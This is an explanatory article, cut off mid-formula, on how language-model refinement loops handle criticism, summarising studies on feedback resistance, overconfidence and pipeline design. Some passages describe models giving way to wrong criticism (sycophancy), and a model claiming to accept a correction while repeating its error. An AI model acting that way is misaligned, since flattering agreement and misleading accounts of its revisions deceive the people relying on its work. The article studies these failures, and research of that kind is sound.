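# Why Language-Model Agents Ignore Critics, and Why Repeated Revision Can Make Their Output Worse

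## How a refinement loop works and where it can fail

In a refinement loop, a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) writes a draft, a second model call criticises it, and the model that wrote the draft revises it. One pass of criticism and revision is called a round, and a loop may run for one round or a dozen. Developers use these loops for code, mathematics, web pages and plans. They also build them into agents, which are programs that let a language model carry out a task over many steps, such as by running commands or editing files.

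Refinement loops have two common problems. Sometimes the next draft doesn't address correct criticism. At other times, the loop continues after the useful changes are done, and correct work gets worse. Both problems depend on what happens within a single round, especially which model call reads which text.

### The roles

The actor is the model call that writes and revises the draft. The critic, which may be another model call or a tool such as a test suite, identifies problems in the draft. Some systems add a planner, which breaks the task into steps before the actor starts. In *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), for example, the planner writes a plan from the task description, and the actor then chooses its actions one at a time with that plan in its prompt. Some papers call the actor a solver, executor, generator or refiner, and the critic a reviewer, evaluator or feedback model.

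In March 2026, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, described a system with all three roles. The user types one to four sentences, such as a request for a program that makes retro video games. The planner expands the request into a product specification, which had 16 features in that case. The generator writes the software. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it and reports bugs. The three pass work to one another as files.

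These components are often one model with different instructions. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a planner, an executor and a reviewer on the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a page of sample code for developers, the generating function and the evaluating function call the same model with different prompts. A model does not remember earlier calls by itself, so criticism reaches the actor only if the surrounding program copies it into the actor's prompt.

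### Self-Refine, step by step

*SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described a loop that needs one model, three prompts and no training. The loop runs as follows, where $x$ is the task, $M$ is the model and $\|$ means joining pieces of text end to end.

1. The model writes a first draft from the task and a drafting prompt: $y_0 = M(p_{gen} \| x)$.
2. The same model, under a feedback prompt, reads the task and the latest draft and writes criticism: $fb_t = M(p_{fb} \| x \| y_t)$.
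3. The program checks a stopping condition. This can be a fixed number of rounds or a signal in the criticism itself, such as a score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds.
4. If the loop goes on, the model writes a new draft under a revision prompt: $y_{t+1} = M(p_{refine} \| x \| y_0 \| fb_0 \| \dots \| y_t \| fb_t)$. Then step 2 comes round again.

One of their examples starts with a function that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which the revised function uses. When refinement stops, the program normally returns the last draft, though for dialogue and acronyms the researchers kept the draft the critic scored highest.

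In the formulas for feedback and revision, the critic reads only the newest draft, while the actor reads every earlier draft and its criticism. Madaan and colleagues kept the history so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. Anthropic's sample code instead gives the actor all its previous attempts but only the latest feedback. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, paired one actor with several critics on olympiad mathematics and allowed a single revision. A provider's rate limit was cutting off one critic's reviews on 29% of the problems, so Tanveer showed every critic only the last 2,000 characters of each solution.

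| Loop | What the critic reads | What the actor reads when revising |
|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | Task, latest draft | Task, all earlier drafts, the criticism of each |
| Anthropic (sample code) | Task, latest draft | Task, all earlier drafts, latest criticism only |
| Tanveer | Problem, end of the solution | Its own solution and the critique |

The stopping rules differ too. Anthropic's sample runs until the evaluator outputs "PASS" and sets no limit on rounds, so a critic that always finds something to improve would keep the loop running indefinitely.

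### What Self-Refine achieved in 2023

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, comparing the refined output with what the same model produced in one go. The average gain was about 20 percentage points. With GPT-4, the share of programs the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On a task that asked for sentences containing 20 to 30 given concepts, coverage rose from 15% to 45%. Most of the benefit came early. Averaged over the three models, the code-optimisation score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one round, 27.9 after two and 28.8 after three.

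The 20-point average, however, mixes different kinds of measurement. For programs and sentences, the researchers scored the output itself. For dialogue, they asked a language model which of two replies was better, and it chose GPT-4's refined reply 74.6% of the time. Human judges, who could also declare a tie, preferred the refined reply in 54% of cases and the original in 16%.

Mathematics was the exception. GPT-4 rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% on grade-school word problems, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, because the models had trouble spotting errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, although its first drafts solved only about 75%, so at least 19 in every 100 drafts were wrong but passed review. When a checker with the right answers identified which drafts to revise, GPT-3.5 rose to 68.9%. The researchers read 35 failed cases from mathematics and code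 optimisation by hand, and traced all but 6% of them to bad feedback rather than bad revision.

Newer models have long outperformed all three, so these figures are outdated, but the loop itself has changed less. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), a model still writes a complete plan, criticises it and revises it until its own critique labels the plan correct.

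*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory of past failures. After a failed attempt, a model reads the record of that attempt and writes a short lesson, and the program puts the last one to three lessons into the prompt for the next attempt. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, this method solved 91% of the problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

### Where the criticism gets its information

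In Self-Refine, the model that wrote the draft also generates the feedback, without any new information. Papers often call this intrinsic self-correction. External feedback gives the actor information it lacked, such as a test result, a grading rubric or a known answer.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) draws the line elsewhere, counting feedback from any separate critique model as external. That is a reasonable way to sort papers, but it can mislead someone building an agent, because a second model given only the task and the draft may add information the first lacks but provides no new observations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies a stricter standard to finished work. An agent's own report can submit the work for checking, but the work counts as complete only on the basis of independently observed evidence.

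Anthropic's loop for designing web pages shows how to identify the outside information an evaluator provides. The generator and the evaluator both had the grading criteria in their prompts, so the new information came from the evaluator's look at the live page.

When a model writes its own tests, it guesses what the correct output should be, but a computer actually runs the code. Reflexion used such tests for programming. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% alone and 68% with Reflexion, but only 52% when Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and kept the reflection. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that self-correction can lower accuracy. Bad tests can also let wrong programs pass. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, about 16% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, and Reflexion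 solved 77% of the problems, slightly fewer than GPT-4 alone.

### Revising an answer or interrupting a task

All these loops wait for a complete attempt, but other critics step in while an agent is still working. In *LLM-Cave* (2025), a test environment for decision-making, a critic rates each action before the agent takes it, and the action goes ahead if the rating exceeds 0.7. (*LLM-Cave* calls the component that proposes actions a planner, but its role is usually called the actor.) *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that watches a research agent and, at each decision point, sends a summary of the evidence to a separate judge. The monitor then does nothing, sends a correction, or reopens a run that the agent had ended.

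In Anthropic's first application-building system, the evaluator graded each feature as the generator finished it. When Anthropic used a stronger model, it moved the evaluator to the end of the build.

Whether criticism comes during a task or after it affects how easily a mistake can be corrected. A program that revises a finished answer can store the old version and go back to it. An agent in the middle of a task may already have deleted a file or sent a message, which going back to an old draft won't undo. But if the critic reviews only the finished work, twenty steps may already depend on one early error.

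### Four places where a round can fail

In their work on planners and reviewers, Yang and colleagues check whether the reviewer correctly flagged a real problem, whether the critique changed the next candidate answer, and whether that change fixed the problem. These steps are usually called detection, uptake and repair. Tanveer's classification adds a fourth possibility, which he calls damage, where a right answer becomes a wrong one. More generally, a regression is any revision that breaks something that was right before.

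Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The actor's first draft is this:

```python
def median(numbers):
    s = sorted(numbers)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The draft sorts the list and returns the middle element, which works for lists of odd length. A list of even length has two middle elements, and the median is their average, which the draft never computes. Three tests check the function. It passes the first two, returning 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 5 for the list containing only 5. It fails the third because it returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, when the correct answer is 2.5.

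Detection fails if the critic approves the buggy code or complains only that it lacks a comment. The bug then remains because the critic hasn't pointed it out.

Now suppose the critic correctly says to average the two middle values for lists of even length. The actor replies that it has fixed the problem but returns the same three lines with a comment added. This is a failure of uptake, but comparing the two texts would miss it, because the added comment counts as a change even though the function behaves exactly as before. Yang and colleagues, working on mathematics, compare the answers that the system carries forward, and they treat a changed answer as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the solver used the critique.

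In another version of the round, the actor responds to the criticism by rewriting the function to return the lower of the two middle values when the list has even length. The third test's result changes from 3 to 2, which is still wrong. Tanveer calls replacing one wrong answer with another "miscorrection".

Or the actor averages two neighbouring elements every time, without checking whether the length is odd or even. The list 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 2.5, so the reported bug is gone. But 3, 1, 2 now gives 1.5, where the first draft gave the correct 2. That is a regression, and it came from a revision that did repair the fault the critic had named. (The single 5 still passes, by luck: Python reads position −1 as the last element, so the function averages 5 with itself.)

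A false alarm from the critic can also cause a regression. If the critic rejects a median function that already works, the actor may break it by following the advice but does no harm by returning it unchanged. Tanveer therefore counts unchanged drafts separately according to whether the original was right or wrong.

In all four versions of the example, the function passes two of the three tests, as the first draft did. A builder who records only the final score would think the loop did nothing, and could not tell whether to replace the critic, change how its criticism reaches the actor, or protect the code that already worked.

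## Finding out whether the critic is wrong or the actor is not using the feedback

When a loop fails to correct a mistake, its builder has to decide whether to improve the critic or the actor. An oracle-feedback test (an oracle is a checker that knows the right answer) helps the builder decide. The builder shows the right answer to whoever writes the feedback but not to the actor, then counts the mistakes that remain. If most mistakes are gone, the ordinary critic was the weak part. If many remain despite clear and accurate feedback, the problem is the actor, and this failure is called feedback resistance.

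Madaan and colleagues used an oracle in their mathematics tests only to identify which drafts needed revising. Here the feedback also explains what went wrong, which gives the actor much more information.

### The Feedback Friction study

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, ran this test on nine tasks. Seven covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), hard science questions (GPQA), questions from many academic subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro) and factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA). The other two were sets of five-digit multiplications, one in base 10 and one in base 16. The actors were three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested with and without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering.

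In each round, the actor answered and a program compared the answer with the answer key. After a wrong answer, the feedback model received the question, the right answer, the history of attempts and, if the dataset had one, a worked solution. The actor then tried again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on each in its prompt. This went on until the answer was right or ten rounds had passed.

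Jiang and colleagues compared three grades of feedback. In the simplest, the actor learned only that its answer was wrong. In the next, the actor's own model saw the right answer and wrote an explanation. In the highest, a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the explanation from the same information. They told both models to identify the faulty step and suggest a way forward without giving the answer, and a filter replaced the answer with "[masked]" if it appeared anyway. In ordinary multiplication, the filter also hid the partial products, because otherwise the actor would only have had to add them up.

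Better feedback made a large difference. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with the highest grade of feedback, 26.7 points more than with feedback that only marked its answer wrong. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Both versions of Claude became almost perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model scored above 20% on base-16 multiplication.

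Some of that improvement could come from having ten tries, but one of the study's side experiments suggests that the feedback also helped. Jiang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 each TriviaQA question 100 times without feedback, and on 122 questions it was right at most about 10% of the time. With feedback, it eventually solved 92 of those questions, or 75%. Even with a 10% chance on every question, ten independent tries would solve only about $1 - 0.9^{10} = 65\%$ of them.

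### How far the models fell short

The study measures each model against a target accuracy, which is the score of an ideal actor that makes full use of the feedback it gets. Perfect use of bad feedback would not solve a problem, so the target can be below 100%. Jiang and colleagues print no formula, but their description of the target and their sorting of the leftover errors suggest this one:

$$\text{target accuracy} = \frac{S + R}{N}$$

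Here $N$ is the number of problems, $S$ is the number the actor solved by the last round, and $R$ is the number it failed despite clear and accurate feedback. The difference between the target and the actor's score is then $R/N$.

After ten rounds, the best models were still 15 to 25 points below target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gap there is roughly five to seven problems.

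Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, read the exchanges and label why each problem stayed unsolved. The table shows the share of these problems that o4-mini attributed to feedback resistance.

| Task | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |

Faulty feedback caused most of the other errors, accounting for 25 to 31% on TriviaQA and MMLU Pro. Those datasets supply only final answers, whereas AIME and GPQA include worked solutions. Feedback seems to be much less reliable when its writer knows the answer but not the reasoning.

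Two people independently labelled a random sample of 50 errors from each task, and o4-mini's labels agreed with theirs 96% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1 mini. This is good evidence that o4-mini's labels follow the study's definitions, but it doesn't show whether an actor disregarded the feedback or tried to follow it and couldn't. A builder would treat those two failures differently.

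One example that Jiang and colleagues present as resistance may instead reflect a mistake in the answer key. The question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, better known as the Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat. The feedback implied that wheat was wrong and suggested checking the historical timeline, but offered no new fact, and the model chose wheat again. There is a good case for wheat, because Norman Borlaug's wheat programme in Mexico began about two decades before the high-yielding rice of the 1960s. If the answer key is wrong, an oracle test can count a correct answer as resistance.

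A more convincing example is a geometry problem that asks for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The correct answer is 1/2. Scout answered 1/4 because it took the region around the centre to be a rectangle with sides half as long. The feedback correctly explained that slanting lines bound the region. When the researchers asked Scout whether its understanding had changed, it answered yes and restated the point about slanting lines. Its next attempt described a square and arrived at 1/4 again. A builder therefore can't treat an actor's acknowledgement of feedback as evidence that it will use the feedback.

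Multiple-choice questions give the clearest evidence of resistance to feedback. MMLU and GPQA questions have four options, so an actor that ruled out each rejected option would reach the right one by its fourth answer, even if it knew nothing about the subject. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

### Possible causes and partial remedies

Overconfidence is an obvious possible cause, and Jiang and colleagues changed their conclusion about it. An earlier version of their paper listed it among the causes they had ruled out. They measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to each token (roughly, each word) of its first answer. On five-digit multiplication, this average did not predict which answers would improve.

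In the version they published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Jiang and colleagues report the opposite, using a measure called semantic entropy. To compute it, one asks the model the same question many times and groups the answers by meaning. If a fraction $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers gives $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Low entropy means high confidence, and it predicted resistance. Entropy and the token average can disagree because a model may word its reasoning differently each time, with many uncertain word choices, and still reach the same wrong number. The token average would then indicate low confidence even though the entropy was 0.

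Jiang and colleagues found little support for the other explanations they tested. On PopQA, improvement had no consistent link with familiarity with the subject, which they judged by Wikipedia page views for the people and things in the questions. Longer reasoning did not reliably make correction harder either, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The models also mostly failed different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, all three failed only two. The overlap was largest on AIME, at 5 of 14.

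They also tried to improve the results by changing how the actor picked its answers. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, by 0.15 each round barely helped, as the answers became more diverse but were rarely right. It worked better to generate 25 answers at the higher temperature, discard any that the actor had already tried, and choose at random from the rest. Scores rose on every type of task but stayed below target. This method depends on knowing that the earlier answers were wrong. In a live loop with an unreliable critic, it could permanently exclude a correct answer.

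Jiang and colleagues say they have no definitive account of the mechanism inside the model. The actor could always see its failed attempts, which complicates any explanation because old drafts can lead to similar errors in new ones.

### How a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Other experiments suggest that models give in to criticism too readily. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave the response of a fictional adviser model and its stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers made the adviser agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed the model its own first choice or replaced it with "xx".

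When the adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, switched in 85.0% of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in only 39.2% when it could see that answer. When the adviser gave no answer and the model could see its own, it never switched.

Kumaran and colleagues ruled out simple copying with an easier task, choosing which of two numbers was even. When they replaced the model's right answer with the wrong one, the model usually corrected it. The effect of seeing the first answer depended on whose it appeared to be. When they attributed it to another model, the switching rate was about the same whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

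The same model also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% confident in its choice and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. With $p$ for the model's confidence and $q$ for the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the first choice is right:

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

The model should keep its answer, but when that answer was hidden, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 0.96. Even advice with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, usually changed its choice when its confidence was below 0.77. Across all advice accuracies, disagreement moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, compared with 1.1 times for agreement.

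GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers that were visible to them. GPT-4o gave too much weight to opposing advice as well, but the researchers couldn't test o1-preview for this because they had no access to its probabilities.

These results are compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues, partly because the two groups counted different things. Kumaran and colleagues counted every switch, whether or not the new answer was right, while the Feedback Friction study counted a changed but still wrong answer as a failure. In the latitude task, the adviser names the alternative, so the model can accept the advice by changing one letter. An actor in the Feedback Friction study had to work out a new answer itself. It also saw all its past attempts, the condition that made Gemma less likely to change its answer.

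The two studies now agree that models are less likely to correct or abandon an answer they are sure of. In a revision loop, a model can therefore keep a wrong answer it is sure of despite correct criticism, or abandon a right answer it is unsure of because of mistaken criticism. Jiang and colleagues could observe only the first failure because their program never sent a right answer back for revision, so accuracy in their loop could not fall.

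A single model can also behave differently from one question to the next. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) scores stubbornness separately from sycophancy, the tendency to give way whether or not the other side is right. GPT-5 showed almost no stubbornness or sycophancy on one multiple-choice question. On another, with reasoning effort at its minimum, its stubbornness score was 0.76, and the share of right answers fell from 37.5% to 22.5% after the exchange. Asking the model how sure it is may not help a builder predict whether it will hold its answer or give way, since the confidence models report reflects commitment more than correctness (Kumaran, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, 2026).

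### Tests on newer models

The actors in the Feedback Friction study date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The closest later test is *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on hard mathematics, programming and reasoning puzzles. A teacher model that had the solution gave hints over several turns, and checks flagged it for revealing the answer in only 0.3% of cases. GPT-5 generally gained more from the hints than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on a mathematics set where their initial scores were almost equal, but every model left many problems unsolved.

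So the shortfall persisted into the next generation, though its size is hard to compare. Klissarov and colleagues counted the problems each model had solved by each turn. That measure doesn't separate failures caused by resistance to feedback from those caused by poor hints or by problems too hard for the model.

Correct feedback can also do harm when the actor follows it. *When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logical questions about an ontology, a formal set of statements about categories and how they relate. The model often answered "unknown" when the statements implied "no". Feedback that included a correct reminder that a fact isn't false just because it is missing scored 14.4 points lower than a plain request to try again, and the model answered "unknown" more often. A builder who saw only the lower score might conclude that the actor was ignoring the hint, when it had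 probably applied the hint too widely.

That comparison was possible only because the researchers had included a plain retry. Without one, a builder can easily credit the critic with repairs the actor would have made anyway. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions with and without feedback on responses with deliberately planted faults. A large model fixed the problem 95.6% of the time with feedback, but still fixed it 86.3% of the time without any. A small model fixed it 77.9% of the time with feedback and 42.7% without.

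*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on planning puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking scored 68% with one prompting method and the most helpful feedback, but with another method its score fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best score with feedback was the same as its score when the program only saved its progress and prompted it again.

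*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) used a stricter control, giving every condition the same budget of generated text. It tested very small code models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) on problems they had never solved in earlier samples. No form of feedback beat generating new attempts without looking at the old ones. This result may not hold for larger models, but the control is easy to copy.

Nearly all these tests use tasks whose answers a program or an answer key can check. An essay or a web page has no single right answer that an oracle could be given. A builder can still plant a known fault in a good draft and see whether the actor removes it, but the result applies only to that kind of fault.

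### Running the test on a working loop

A builder can run a small version of the test in six steps.

1. Collect first drafts on tasks with known answers or a trusted test suite, say 100 wrong ones and 50 right ones. Save them so that every condition starts from the same drafts.
2. Have the actor revise each wrong draft in separate calls: once with a plain request to try again, once with the loop's own critic, and once with oracle feedback. Give each condition the same settings and a similar budget of generated text.
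3. Write the oracle feedback from a worked solution, and remove the final answer. Before looking at the revisions, read the feedback from both critics and mark whether each piece is clear and accurate.
4. Check whether the faulty behaviour changed and whether the draft is now right. Compare answers or test results, not wording.
5. Where a draft is still wrong after good feedback, give the actor the exact corrected step. If it now succeeds, more specific feedback may be enough. If it fails again, the task may be beyond it.
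6. Run the 50 right drafts through the ordinary loop and count how many it breaks.

Here is a tally with invented numbers for the 100 wrong drafts.

| Outcome | Plain retry | Loop's own critic | Oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback clear and accurate | n/a | 45 | 94 |
| Of those, faulty behaviour changed | n/a | 38 | 80 |
| Of those, draft became right | n/a | 33 | 70 |
| Became right without good feedback | 20 | 5 | 0 |
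| Total repaired | 20 | 38 | 70 |

The actor repaired 18 more drafts with the loop's own critic than with a plain retry, so the critic helps. But the critic found the real fault in only 45 drafts. The actor repaired 33 of those (73%), about the same rate as with good oracle feedback (70 of 94, or 74%), so the critic should be improved before the actor. Before starting, the builder should check how the actor did with oracle feedback on the same 45 drafts, because critics tend to catch the easier faults.

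The actor could also improve, since it left 24 drafts wrong despite good oracle feedback. In 14 of them the faulty behaviour never changed, and in the other 10 the actor changed it but the draft was still wrong. If the loop's own critic had instead found the fault in 90 drafts and the actor had still repaired only 38, it would make sense to improve the actor first.

With 100 drafts, a rate near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between conditions is weak evidence of a real effect.

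The loop can also break drafts that were already right, which reduces its net gain. Suppose the critic wrongly rejects 10 of the 50 right drafts and the actor then breaks 6 of them, or 12% of the 50. If 60 of every 100 first drafts are right in normal use, the loop will repair about 15 of the 40 wrong ones and break about 7 of the 60 right ones. The net gain is about 8 tasks in 100, roughly half the gain estimated from the wrong drafts alone.

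## Passing a critique to the actor in a pipeline of roles

An actor may fail to correct a mistake even when the feedback is perfect. In a pipeline of separate roles, the program around the model can also cause this failure, because it determines where the critique appears in the actor's prompt, whether the actor gets another turn after reading it, and which draft is returned.

Yang and colleagues measured this most closely. They compared a pipeline of planner, executor and reviewer with an open discussion among three equal agents, using gpt-oss-120b for every agent in both setups.

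### How the critique reaches the actor

In the pipeline, the executor is the actor. The reviewer reads the problem, the planner's plan and the executor's solution, then writes a critique containing a diagnosis and an instruction for fixing the fault. The critique ends with one of three tags, which send the work back to the planner, send it back to the executor, or approve it. The program copies the critique into a separate "advice" field in the next prompt. The executor can acknowledge the advice and still return its old answer.

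Each attempt allows two rounds. The program then submits an answer to an evaluator that has the correct one. If the answer is wrong, the evaluator returns a hint that doesn't reveal the solution, and the pipeline can try again, up to three attempts in all.

One problem in the study asks for the largest starting value $a_0$ that keeps this sequence bounded:

$$a_{n+1} = a_n^2 - 2^{-(2020 \cdot 2^n - 1)}$$

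The executor answered 1. The reviewer found a false step in its argument, and the executor answered 1 again. In the second review, the reviewer explained that some starting values just above 1 also work, and proposed $\sqrt{1+2^{-2019}}$. The program submitted 1, which was wrong.

The reviewer's answer was also wrong, although Yang and colleagues present the case as one where a useful critique never reached the submitted answer. The correct value is $1+2^{-2020}$, whose square is $1+2^{-2019}+2^{-4040}$, so the reviewer's value is slightly too small, and copying it would have failed too. The second review also came at the end of the second round, when the executor apparently had no turn left in that attempt.

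Criticism works differently in the open discussion. The three agents report how confident they are, and the program uses these reports to choose who speaks next. Once there is a candidate answer, each agent can approve it, reject it or propose a replacement, and the program submits an answer only if all three approve it. In one example, the candidate was a list of even numbers ending at 1,024. One agent proposed ending the list at 1,022, the program replaced the candidate with the new list, and the group approved it, which was the right answer.

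### Accuracy and cost

The test used 4,181 competition problems from Omni-MATH 2, which sorts them into ten difficulty tiers. Yang and colleagues also tested a model that answered once and a single agent that could retry after hints but had no reviewer.

| Design | Solved at first submission | Solved in the end | Tokens per problem | Evaluator calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 | 1.00 |
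| Single agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 | 1.69 |
| Pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 | 2.19 |
| Open discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 | 1.35 |

On the two easiest tiers, the extra agents added at most about 2 percentage points over the single agent. On tiers 6 to 9, the pipeline added about 10 to 16 points and the discussion about 14 to 20.

The evaluator was also gpt-oss-120b. Two other models graded the same answers, and each disagreed with it on 4 to 6% of them, which is as large as the gap between the pipeline and the discussion. But on the hard problems, the disputed answers were split almost evenly between the two designs, so grading errors probably don't explain the gap.

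The extra accuracy was expensive. Compared with the single agent, both designs used about 5.5 million more tokens for each additional problem they solved. The evaluator may also cost money or time, for instance if each check is a laboratory test. Yang and colleagues combine the two costs in one formula, where $T$ is the tokens per problem, $V$ the evaluator calls per problem, $A$ the share of problems solved and $\lambda$ the cost of one evaluator call, measured in tokens:

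$$\text{cost per solved problem} = \frac{T + \lambda V}{A}$$

By this measure, the single agent is always more efficient than the pipeline. The pipeline is more efficient than the discussion if a check counts as fewer than about 210,000 tokens. The discussion becomes more efficient than the single agent only when a check counts as about 990,000 tokens or more. A builder with a fast test suite would therefore choose either group design only if the extra problems it solved were worth much more than the average problem.

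### Detection, uptake and repair

Yang and colleagues measured each step separately to find out where criticism was lost. In the table, a correct rejection means the reviewer rejected a draft with a wrong answer. In the discussion, the agents' votes on a candidate count as reviews of that candidate.

| Measure | What it counts | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer precision | Share of rejections that were correct | 86.1% | 64.4% |
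| Reviewer recall | Share of wrong drafts rejected | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Coupling rate | Share of correct rejections after which the next answer was different | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | Share of correct rejections after which the answer became right | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Neglect rate | Share of wrong drafts that kept the same wrong answer to the end of the attempt | 48.8% | 26.2% |

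The pipeline had the more precise reviewer, but the pipeline's answer changed after only a third of the correct rejections. The coupling rate varied little with difficulty. On tiers 6 to 9, it was 32 to 37% in the pipeline and 93 to 96% in the discussion.

Low uptake was only part of the problem, because the pipeline's revisions were also worse. When the answer did change after a correct rejection, it became right 15.1% of the time in the pipeline and 30.6% in the discussion. Multiplying uptake by this success rate gives the repair rate:

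$$0.336 \times 0.151 \approx 0.051 \qquad 0.935 \times 0.306 \approx 0.286$$

If the pipeline had taken up critiques as often as the discussion did, with its own success rate unchanged, it would have repaired about 14% of the drafts, half the discussion's rate. Even in the discussion, about seven in ten of the changed answers were still wrong. Tanveer reports that *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found the same difficulty in four model families, where 53 to 94% of revisions were wrong after a model had flagged an error.

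A rejection counts as correct if the draft was wrong, even if the reviewer gave a bad reason, so an executor that kept its answer wasn't always ignoring good advice. The neglect rate also includes wrong drafts that the reviewer approved. The pipeline's reviewer missed about a quarter of the wrong drafts, which could account for up to half of the neglect.

The reviewer's precision may also overstate its ability to judge answers. Its prompt told it never to approve an answer while the advice field contained a failure verdict from the evaluator, so some rejections on later attempts were automatic. Those rejections were probably correct more often than usual because the remaining problems were harder.

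### Making the critique harder to ignore

Yang and colleagues then changed how the pipeline delivered criticism and reran all 4,181 problems. In one version, the executor had to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's points. In another, the program put the critique in the executor's main working context with the current draft, instead of in a separate advice field.

| Version of the pipeline | Problems solved | Neglect rate | Reviewer-guided repair rate |
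|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 85.2% | 48.8% | 5.1% |
| Forced acknowledgement | 82.5% | 79.2% | 3.2% |
| Critique in the working context | 86.3% | 69.8% | 4.4% |

Requiring the model to acknowledge the critique made all the results worse. The researchers suggest that the acknowledgement gave the model an easy way to comply without changing its answer. Llama 4 Scout behaved similarly in the Feedback Friction study, where it restated a correction and then repeated its mistake.

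Moving the critique into the working context had a less clear effect. The pipeline solved about 46 more problems than before, a gain of 1.1 percentage points, but the neglect rate rose from 48.8% to 69.8%. The coupling rate fell from 33.6% to either 22.7% or 24.7%; the paper gives both figures.

Yang and colleagues see these results as a sign, though not proof, that an actor is more likely to use criticism presented more directly. The results support this when the new placement is compared with forced acknowledgement. But the unmodified pipeline is the better comparison for a change of placement, and uptake was worse than in that pipeline. The researchers suggest that, with the new placement, some problems were solved before they needed a correct rejection, so the problems left in the count were harder. This could be true, but the experiment doesn't test it. Changing the placement may improve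 accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show that it does so by making the actor respond to more of the criticism.

The researchers also checked whether the executor needed more turns. A version with a larger revision budget averaged 2.06 rounds instead of 1.17, solved 86.3% of the problems, and used 557,000 tokens per problem. The extra turns helped a little, but the pipeline still did worse than the discussion.

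The comparison between the pipeline and the discussion can't isolate a cause either, because the two designs differ in their prompts, memory, number of agents that can propose answers, number of rounds and submission rule. Review produced a net gain of 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the discussion, counting every change whether or not a rejection came before it. That small difference suggests that much of the discussion's lead came from better candidate answers before review began.

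### When the critic is wrong

An actor that ignores good criticism may also ignore bad criticism. When the pipeline's reviewer rejected a correct answer, the answer was still correct at the end of the attempt 92% of the time, compared with 71% in the discussion. Rejections were also wrong more often in the discussion (36%) than in the pipeline (14%).

These rates give the net effect of a rejection. If $P$ is the reviewer's precision, $R$ the share of correct rejections that lead to a repair, and $H$ the share of false alarms that break a right answer, then

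$$\text{net gain per rejection} = PR - (1-P)H$$

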